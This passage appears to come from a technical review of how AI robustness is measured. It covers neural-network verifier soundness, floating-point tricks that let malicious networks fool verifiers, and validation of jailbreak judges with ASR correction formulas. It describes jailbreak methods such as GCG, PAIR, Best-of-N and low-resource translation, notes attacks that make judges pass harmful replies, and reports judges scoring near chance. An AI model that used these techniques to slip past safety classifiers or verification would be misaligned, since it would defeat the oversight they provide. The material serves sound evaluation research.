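In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four convolutional networks with 36 hidden counterexamples in total. One bug shrank ε and narrowed the calculated range of every neuron. The first false proof appeared when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. The other bug discarded a random share of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound, like the lost half in the toy example, and caused no false proof until that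 share reached 38% to 45%.

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark works, since it detected bugs that were large enough. But a verifier that throws away a third of its subproblems is badly broken, and it would have passed on all four networks. The networks are hard to verify, so a verifier with a moderate bug probably runs out of time before completing a false proof. Passing SoundnessBench is therefore better evidence against large errors than against subtle ones.

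### What competitions can catch

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one and gives nothing for no answer. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems, so they accept a claimed proof unless another entrant supplies a valid counterexample. If another entrant does so with probability p, a false proof earns 10(1 − p) − 150p points on average. This is positive whenever p is below 1/16, so an unsound verifier gains points from its bug on a test where nobody can find counterexamples.

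The vision-transformer test still has this weakness. Its designers attacked each picture with PGD from 1,000 random starts and removed those where the attack succeeded, which eliminated almost every picture with an adversarial example. They warn in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) that the test may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 a verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 pictures, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, claimed 123. No entrant found a counterexample, so ACT received the top score. Its 200 out of 200 is surprising because on a test with ordinary convolutional networks, ACT proved only 35 of 200 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's 200 proofs is wrong, but running it on SoundnessBench's two vision transformers would be an obvious check.

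The 2025 competition included a 50-problem version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 problems, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA, another verifier, reported proofs for 18. These answers contradict each other, yet the main scoring gave all of them full points.

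The organisers had found that a counterexample can break the property on one computer but not on another because rounding differs, so they published a second set of scores that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In these scores, NeuralSAT's errors across the main tests rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20. The increases are exactly 12 and 18, so the disputed proofs very likely account for all of them. In a test on small photographs, a verifier called NNV had come first with 190 claimed proofs, but with the tolerance 19 of them counted as errors and it came last.

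The 50 counterexamples α,β-CROWN found are little evidence of whether its proofs are sound, because it didn't have to prove anything to find them. Huan Zhang co-leads the α,β-CROWN team and helped design SoundnessBench, so the team knew the benchmark well. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever verifiers become able to find the hidden counterexamples.

The organisers changed the rules again for 2026. A counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly. If the network's output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrules other entrants' proofs. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the entrant that found the counterexample still gets full points but the proofs remain valid, so contradictory answers can both earn points. The penalty counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many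 proofs were false. One new verifier, Agate, had 955 penalties, and its developer mentions a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT had 8 penalties and α,β-CROWN had 1.

Another test, SAT ReLU, uses 100 small networks with known answers. Each network encodes a logical formula, and 50 of the formulas have a solution while 50 don't. Each input stands for a variable that is true (1) or false (0). One output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the formula, and a second output becomes positive if any input lies between 0 and 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that always gives up would score zero, and one that always claims a proof would be wrong on the 50 networks whose formulas have a solution.

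Four entrants solved all 100 problems in 2026. One of them, Vibecheck, finished second overall, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. But the test networks have only one hidden layer, so a perfect score doesn't show that a verifier handles pooling or transformers correctly. Ladner and colleagues still suggest using such known answers as ground truth in future competitions.

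### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

A verifier usually proves something about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. This rounding can cause errors in the verifier's calculation and, separately, in the deployed network's.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that ignoring rounding can produce false proofs. They searched an already trained network for inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a *complete* verifier, which is designed to settle every case eventually. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in the optimisation program that a complete verifier relied on.

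Careful verifiers avoid these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this isn't enough for a deployed network. The paper calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for the network as it actually runs.

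The order of addition alone can put a deployed network's output outside bounds that a verifier correctly proved for the real-number network. In double precision, a computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and may round it to 2⁵³. Suppose a network has to add 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1. A verifier that adds them in this order gets exactly 1 and correctly proves that the real-number result is 1. If the deployed network adds 2⁵³ and 1 first and rounds the sum to 2⁵³, subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0, which is outside the proven bounds. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

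An attacker can exploit this. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which keeps fewer digits. A network could contain this sum and use the result to decide whether to swap its classes. It would behave well in a verifier that uses double precision but misclassify most pictures when deployed in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior changes in this way with the precision or the order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

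These networks are malicious, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about untampered networks. In those, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. Requiring a proven margin well above zero would probably guard against many accidental errors, but an attacker can amplify a rounding difference until it exceeds any fixed margin.

Verifying a network with exact arithmetic helps only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Otherwise, the verifier has to account for the deployed network's precision and every possible order of operations, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder computationally. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible alternative. An attack can complement the proof if it runs on the deployed system, because any failure it finds there is real.

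### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a separate, much smaller program to check. The check doesn't depend on the verifier's code or on how the verifier found the proof.

In the original toy example, with the margin a − b + 0.5, the proof would list the two parts of the input range and show why neither contains a counterexample. Between 0 and 1, a equals x and b equals 0, so a counterexample would need x + 0.5 ≤ 0. Since x is at least 0, this implies 0.5 ≤ 0, a contradiction. Between 1 and 2, a equals x and b equals x − 1, so the margin is always 1.5. The checker checks the arithmetic and confirms that the two parts cover the whole range from 0 to 2. If the verifier had left out one part, the checker would reject the proof. A proof for a real network may have thousands of parts, each with many inequalities, but the checker can go through them without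 searching.

Zhou and colleagues object that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to one base program and can't test the many others. Both recent VNN-COMP reports list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

The table compares this remedy with the other two on four faults from this section. The last column is a judgment about a typical checker, because nobody has run one on these cases.

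| Fault | Comparing verifiers | Planted counterexamples | Checked proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou's errors on vision transformers | Missed, because no entrant had a counterexample | Found, 19 of 20 | Probably found |
| Pooling bug in auto_LiRPA | Missed if both verifiers use the library | Found in two networks, missed in a third | Found if the checker interprets the layer correctly |
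| Discarding a third of the subproblems | Found only if another verifier has a counterexample | Missed in all four networks tested | Found |
| Network that reacts to rounding | Missed by every verifier tested | Found only if the tester plants such a network and runs it as deployed | Missed if the proof concerns real numbers |

Checked proofs offer the strongest protection against bugs in the search because they cover each answer, while the other two remedies only sample the verifier's behaviour. But a checked proof is reliable only if the checker interprets the problem correctly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives an example from Sundance, a solver for logical problems in program verification. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, and then produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. A checker that looked only at that proof accepted it. A neural network checker could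 make the same kind of mistake if it took its description of a pooling layer from auto_LiRPA.

### Testing the checkers

Checkers can have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports errors in three existing checkers for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads 010 as 8 instead of 10. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, it wrongly finds a contradiction and accepts a one-line proof that the formula has no solution. A related program, lrat-check, accepts a final step with no supporting steps.

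The planted defects described in the first section came from the same project, which built its own checkers for logic solvers and proved them correct. The 14 defects that got through were in the code and rules around the proven parts:

| Type of planted defect | Planted | Missed before repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Bypassing a proof step | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that can't fail, such as comparing a file with itself | 7 | 7 |
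| Printing the wrong verdict | 3 | 3 |

The last type is the most worrying. In one case, the checker correctly rejected a proof, but a hidden setting made the program report the proof as verified. Proving the checker's logic correct doesn't prevent this if the code that reports the result is outside that proof. The first repair stopped this defect, but two new variants got past it. After further repairs, the tests came back clean, but they reran the attacks the repairs were written for, so a new attack might still succeed.

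The project also made small random changes to code that a program verifier had already approved, to test whether the verifier would reject them. Of 492 changed versions that still compiled, it rejected 396, or 80.5%. Some of the other changes were harmless, or only made a checker reject valid proofs. But six handwritten changes to the code that prints the verdict all passed at first, and one version printed "verified" for every rejected proof. The original tests for the parser that turns input files into formulas for one type of problem missed 15 of 18 targeted changes, three of which could have led to false proofs. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18.

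These checkers work on logical formulas, so the rates don't apply to neural network checkers. But a neural network checker also has to read a file and report a verdict, and planted errors can test both steps, for example a network file with an unusual stride or a proof with one part missing.

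## Checking that a counted failure is a real one

An attack's success counts against the target only if the target's answer is really wrong. Evaluators of image classifiers usually assume it is wrong if the change to the picture is within the allowed limit, while evaluators of chatbots rely on a judge. Either way, they can count acceptable behaviour as a failure.

### Pictures that change class

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes within the budget preserve the correct label. They attacked their own CIFAR10 classifier, whose robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack was a record at the time. After the attack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The team called a picture *valid*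 if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the pictures, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, because the attack had made the picture look like a different animal or vehicle. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the classifier's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

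The size of this correction is uncertain, partly because all three people belonged to the team. They were 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals, but they labelled the originals second, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. The team also checked only the pictures that the classifier got wrong. If an attack blurs a frog until nobody recognises it but the classifier still labels it "frog", the picture counts as correct. Removing invalid pictures from the failures but not the successes can only raise the score, so 79.49% is probably a little too high.

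False failures probably matter most for the best classifiers. An attack can fool a weak classifier with changes that mean nothing to people, but a robust one tends to fail only when the picture starts to look like something else. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect in another defence, where changes within 8/255 made a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain. It reports that this happened "not infrequently" but gives no count. If Bartoldson and colleagues' human raters had labelled the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would have been 90.46%. To score much higher, a classifier would have to give the original label to pictures in which people can no longer see the original object.

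*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of pictures from *unrestricted* attacks, which don't have to stay within a small distance of the original, and found that people could easily tell them from authentic pictures. But ratings like these don't show whether the classifier's answer was wrong, because a picture can be visibly altered and still show the same object, such as a stop sign with graffiti on it.

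### Texts that change meaning

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and the classifier's switch from positive to negative counted as a failure. People rated whether the attacks' changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4.

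TextFooler rejects a replacement if the new word or sentence is not similar enough to the original, on a scale that ends at 1. Morris and colleagues then made the attack stricter by raising the minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences and adding a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word limit had the largest effect, since removing it alone brought the success rate back up to 53–87%. Strict limits also reject some replacements that people would accept, so the success rate for valid examples probably lies between the strict and loose figures.

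Loose limits can also make the weaker attack look stronger. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler allowed replacement words that were less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues applied TextFooler's limits to both search methods, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%, although GeneticAttack's search needed about 40 times as many queries.

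An attack can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label a mix of altered and unaltered reviews as positive or negative. They correctly labeled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, close to the 88.78% for unaltered ones. Most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers were therefore probably real, even when the attack had mangled the sentence. The figure for two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, was only 55.4%, when guessing would give 50%.

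The unaltered reviews serve as a control. Over all nine attacks in the study, people gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered reviews, compared with 11.22% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 percentage points, although Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the 28.14% to them.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of texts altered to fool language models, kept only the examples on which human annotators agreed. This removed more than 85% of the successes for most attacks and left every attack with a success rate below 11%. Some of the removed texts were ambiguous, so the share whose correct label had changed is smaller than the share removed.

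### Comparing a judge with people

A chatbot's reply has no original label to compare it with, so a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded, and the judge's errors directly affect the attack success rate. Some tests of agents avoid this problem by using an oracle instead of a judge.

An evaluator validates a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on the same replies. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-successes that it marks as successes. Many reports give only the raw agreement, which can mislead when most replies are the same kind. If 90 out of 100 replies are refusals and the other 10 are real successes, a judge that labels every reply harmless agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but has a TPR of zero.

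*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each used the "harmful" label as often as they did but assigned it at random. In the example both are 0.90, so κ is 0. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality. The difference may be larger or smaller for safety judges, depending on how unevenly the replies split between harmful and harmless.

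A high kappa on ordinary replies may not carry over to replies from an attacked chatbot. Those replies may be garbled, wrap the forbidden content in a story, or sound dangerous but contain no usable help. A judge that has mostly seen plain refusals and plain compliance may misclassify them.

### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how judges perform on replies that differ in three ways from the ones people usually validate judges on. In *attack shift*, the attack changes the style of the replies. In *model shift*, the replies come from a different chatbot, and in *data shift*, they are about a different topic.

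The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400, and put them to four open models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3-32B. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting sends the request without any disguise.
- GCG adds a string of characters that a search has found to make the model comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide that search.
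- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters and tries up to 10,000 times.

A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1, and annotators then labelled only the replies that scored above 0.5. They used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. Annotators were to assess whether the model had tried to comply, so malware that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. A judge that measures usable help would disagree with such labels even though it was correct by its own standard.

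The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired annotators to label another 4,272. The annotators had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of their decisions about whether a reply was harmful. Label errors on that scale can't explain the results that follow.

The judges tested were Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The researchers used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the four judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy varied by topic and by the combination of attack and model. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies but 58% of those from the larger of the two Gemma models.

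A judge that ranks replies well could still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly chosen. The researchers therefore calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the AUROC was between 0.48 (GCG-REINFORCE) and 0.64 (GCG), so moving the threshold would have helped very little.

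The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N makes many attempts at each request, and each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful after a single flag, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

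### Judges that agree and are wrong

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. The study measures their agreement on a reply as

S = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of judges that call the reply harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests, the average S was close to 1 although the judges were consistently wrong.

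The researchers collected 971 replies that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly, and released them as a benchmark called JudgeStressTest. These replies make up 35% of the balanced set. If four judges with 55% accuracy made independent mistakes, the share would be about 24%. The higher share suggests that the judges make many of the same mistakes. Further evidence comes from testing each judge on the replies that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges, with accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies.

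The study also offers an easier benchmark, ReliableBench, with the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, averaging 70%. But the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the accuracy, so some of the improvement is luck. If all 100 requests were equally hard to judge and each had about 27 labelled replies, picking the best 41 would still raise the average by roughly 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. A model's robustness on these 41 requests may also differ from its robustness on all 100.

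### How the filter affects the result

Every reply labelled in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had been convincing enough for StrongREJECT to flag. If an attack produces 1,000 replies, StrongREJECT might flag 100, and most of the other 900 might be plain refusals. A second judge that is right about 55 of the flagged replies and 880 of the others would be 55% accurate on the flagged replies but 93.5% accurate overall. Earlier validation studies used a broader mix of replies, so their high agreement and the new study's near-chance accuracy can both be correct.

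The study attributes the low accuracy to shifts in attack, model and topic, but its results suggest that the filter also contributed. Direct prompts don't disguise the request, so the replies to them should be the most like those in ordinary validation sets, but for Llama-3.1-8B they were among the hardest to judge. The study can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the filter because it has no labelled replies that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

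For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about missed successes. If 30 of the 900 unflagged replies in the example were harmful, nobody would have labelled them, and missing them would not have lowered any judge's measured accuracy. The filter may also explain why replies did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. According to an appendix, it had probably removed most of the refusals from the early stages.

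The evidence on false positives is stronger, because a reported ASR depends on exactly the replies that a judge flags. Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. This figure applies to the study's mix of attacks and models and could be very different for another mix.

The version of the paper dated March 17, 2026 contradicts itself on several numbers:

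| Quantity | Conflicting figures | More likely figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 6,642 and 6,442 | 6,642, the sum of the two batches |
| Share of replies rated harmful | 78% in the text, but 1,437 of 6,642 by count | 22%, because the paper also says that higher harm ratings were rarer |
| Average judge accuracy before selecting ReliableBench | 57% and 53% | Unclear, so the gain is 13 or 17 points |

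The second contradiction matters most. Anyone who relied on the percentage would think that StrongREJECT's flags were right 78% of the time.

### Judges on unfiltered replies

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, labelled unflagged replies as well as flagged ones. Their benchmark, HAJailBench, has 11,100 human-labelled replies from 11 target models, produced by 11 attacks and by plain requests. The human-labelled ASR ranges from 4.9% for plain requests to 58.8% for the strongest attack, so the benchmark has plenty of successes and failures of each kind.

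| Judge | Kappa against human labels |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 |
| Debate between copies of Qwen3-14B | 0.73 |
| JailJudge's method with Qwen3-14B | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.05 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | −0.01 |

In the debate, one copy of the model argues that the reply is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. The results show that some judges can handle attacked replies fairly well. But LlamaGuard-3 did no better than chance here either, so the filter can't fully explain its poor results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. That paper did not test GPT-4o as a judge.

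GPT-4o's score may be slightly too high because its ratings helped decide which human labels were reviewed. One person, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each rated every reply from 1 to 10. Two more people reviewed a reply only if the highest and lowest of these three ratings were more than two points apart. A human mistake was therefore less likely to trigger a review if GPT-4o made the same mistake. Lin and colleagues hid the models' ratings from the reviewers, but this doesn't remove the bias in how replies were selected for review.

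Judges can also make the opposite error and count a harmful reply as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues, which found that small changes in style can greatly increase the share of harmful replies that judges miss. It also cites another study, which found that attacks aimed at the judge could make it pass every harmful reply as safe. A judge can therefore overstate the success of one attack and understate that of another, and an average error rate would hide both problems.

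### When experts disagree

All these error rates treat human labels as correct, but trained people can disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They used the same instructions and the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

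Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). The ICC is close to 1 when the scores vary because the replies differ, and close to 0 when they vary mostly because the raters differ or are inconsistent. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the lowest acceptable value, but the psychiatrists' ICC was between 0.087 and 0.295. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and least about replies on ADHD.

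Much of the disagreement was systematic, with some psychiatrists consistently scoring up to 1.69 points higher than others on a five-point scale. With the largest gap, a reply that one psychiatrist scores 4 would typically get about 2.3 from another, below a pass mark of 3. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their scores to different approaches to treatment. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores produces a label that may not match anybody's view, and adding more raters would only make that average more precise.

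The study shows that expertise and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. It can't be used to predict how much annotators will disagree about jailbreaks, because the replies were ordinary and the quality of mental health support is probably harder to agree on than whether a chatbot has written malware. A judge can look inaccurate only because it follows a different but defensible standard, so on contested topics evaluators should report how well it matches each expert, not just the majority.

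The right number of raters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. Labeling many items with a few raters each worked better for comparisons with the majority answer.

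### A procedure for validating a judge

Google issued guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it advises evaluators to score the same output several times to see whether the judge is stable, compare the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use more than one judge. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. Relying on agreement is risky if the models share mistakes, as the four judges above did. Disagreement is still useful for choosing which replies people should check first.

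Another Google document, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples and write down their reasons. These labels can expose gaps in the criteria, but they are far too few to measure error rates for each attack. Fifty samples spread over five attacks and four chatbots leave two or three for each pair. The document also suggests saving time by having experts correct labels drafted by a language model. An expert who sees a draft may go along with it, so labels made this way can overstate how well a judge agrees with people.

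*Blind* labelling avoids this problem. *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step, checked whether the solutions were still correct after its attacks had altered them. Three researchers examined 500 attacked solutions without knowing which attack had produced each one or how the model under test had scored it. Their agreement was high, and the study excluded the solutions that the attacks had made incorrect.

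A validation that avoids the main faults described above would go as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a successful attack before labelling. The criteria should cover partial help, instructions that wouldn't work and harmful content inside fiction, with examples of borderline cases. Try them on a small batch, revise them, and then leave them unchanged.
2. For each attack and target, draw random samples from the replies the judge flagged and from those it didn't. Record how many replies each sample represents.
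3. Hide the judge's verdict and the names of the attack and target, and shuffle the replies. Have two people label each reply independently, and report their kappa. A third person can settle disagreements, but keep the original labels.
4. Estimate the TPR and FPR separately for each attack and target, giving each sample the weight of the group it came from.

The weights in step 4 make a large difference. Take an invented attack that produces 10,000 replies from one chatbot:

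| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labelled by people | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 400 | 8 | 190 |

The judge found an estimated 300 of 490 harmful replies, so its TPR is 61%. It also flagged about 200 of the 9,510 harmless ones, an FPR of 2.1%. If the tester had pooled the 600 labels, the TPR would have been 94% and the FPR 17%, both far too high. If people had labelled only the flagged replies, the tester would know that the judge's precision was 60% but not that it had missed about 190 harmful replies.

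The estimate of missed successes is still rough because it depends on only eight harmful replies. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group runs from about 80 to 370 harmful replies, which puts the TPR between about 45% and 79%. Labelling more unflagged replies would narrow the range. A second judge could also pick out suspicious ones for extra labelling, as long as the tester corrects for oversampling them and still samples some of the rest.

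Estimating a separate error rate for each attack and target takes many more labels than estimating a single overall rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had at least 105 labelled replies for every attack-target pair, which still leaves a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points on each accuracy figure. If the budget can't cover that many labels, it is better to validate the judge on fewer attacks than to assume that one error rate applies to all of them.

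The same procedure works for altered pictures and reviews. People should label a mixed sample of altered items the classifier misclassified, altered items it classified correctly, and unaltered items. The unaltered items show how often people get the label wrong anyway.

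## How scoring errors and repeated attempts change the success rate

A developer tests two chatbots with the same harmful requests and the same judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is 46% for chatbot A and 60% for chatbot B. People check a sample of the verdicts and find that the judge is 80% accurate on both. The two chatbots may still fail equally often. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

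### What an ASR estimates

An ASR describes one list of requests, one judge and one set of replies. The developer wants to know the more general attack success probability, α, which is Chouldechova and colleagues' term for the probability that a request of the kind in the threat model gets a genuinely harmful reply. To define α, the developer has to specify what counts as harmful, which requests matter and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts. The ASR only estimates α, because the judge approximates the definition of harm and the list includes only some of the requests that matter.

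Comparing two ASRs makes sense under two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means the two values of α would be worth comparing even if we knew them exactly. A drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, however many patients take part. *Measurement validity* means each ASR measures its own α accurately.

A bad list of requests can make a measurement invalid before the judge sees any replies. Chu and colleagues tested chatbots with 160 requests that were supposed to violate companies' usage policies, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Without any attack, the 160 requests had attack success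 rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and some of the replies counted as successes were ordinary helpful answers.

### The same true rate, two different scores

Suppose the list of requests is fine and only the judge makes mistakes. A share α of the replies are real successes, and the judge flags a share TPR of them. The other 1 − α are not successes, and the judge flags a share FPR of those. The average ASR is therefore

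E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

In the example, half of each chatbot's replies are harmful, but the judge makes different mistakes on them:

| Per 1,000 replies | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's TPR and FPR | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

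Solving the equation for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen about estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The ASR is higher than α when α is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), and lower when α is above it. This threshold is 40% for A and 75% for B. A robust target's α is usually far below the threshold, so judge errors tend to make the target look weaker than it is. If B complied with 1% of requests, its ASR would still be about 31%.

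The turning point is also a quick way to check someone else's correction. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that works over long conversations, reports an average ASR of 70.6%, an FPR of 12% and a miss rate of 15%. These error rates put the turning point at 44%, so the true rate should be higher than 70.6%. The paper states the right formula but prints a corrected rate of about 70%, with a range of 68% to 73%. Applying the formula to its numbers gives 0.586/0.73, or 80%.

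A judge's errors can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger disagreement when they ran eight attacks on three open models. An attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong, ranked first, with an ASR of 96.0%, when the judge counted every reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model was the judge. In 31 of the 50 final replies to this attack, Vicuna only translated the request back into English.

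The formula doesn't work for a judge like the phrase matcher, which flags nearly every reply to this attack, harmful or not. TPR − FPR is then close to zero, so a tiny error in either rate causes a large change in the result.

### Why correcting for precision is not enough

A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends it for all papers that report an ASR. The result, TPR·α, counts only the flagged replies that are really harmful, so it removes false positives but still omits the successes that the judge missed. The corrected figures, 38% for A and 45% for B, are therefore too low, and B still looks worse. Dividing them by the TPR would give the true success rate, α.

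In Gao's results on 596 human-labelled replies, three general chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but TPRs between 0.06 and 0.65. If the true success rate were 50%, the precision-corrected ASR would be 3% with the lowest TPR and about 33% with the highest. A classifier trained for the task had a TPR of 0.974, which would give about 49%.

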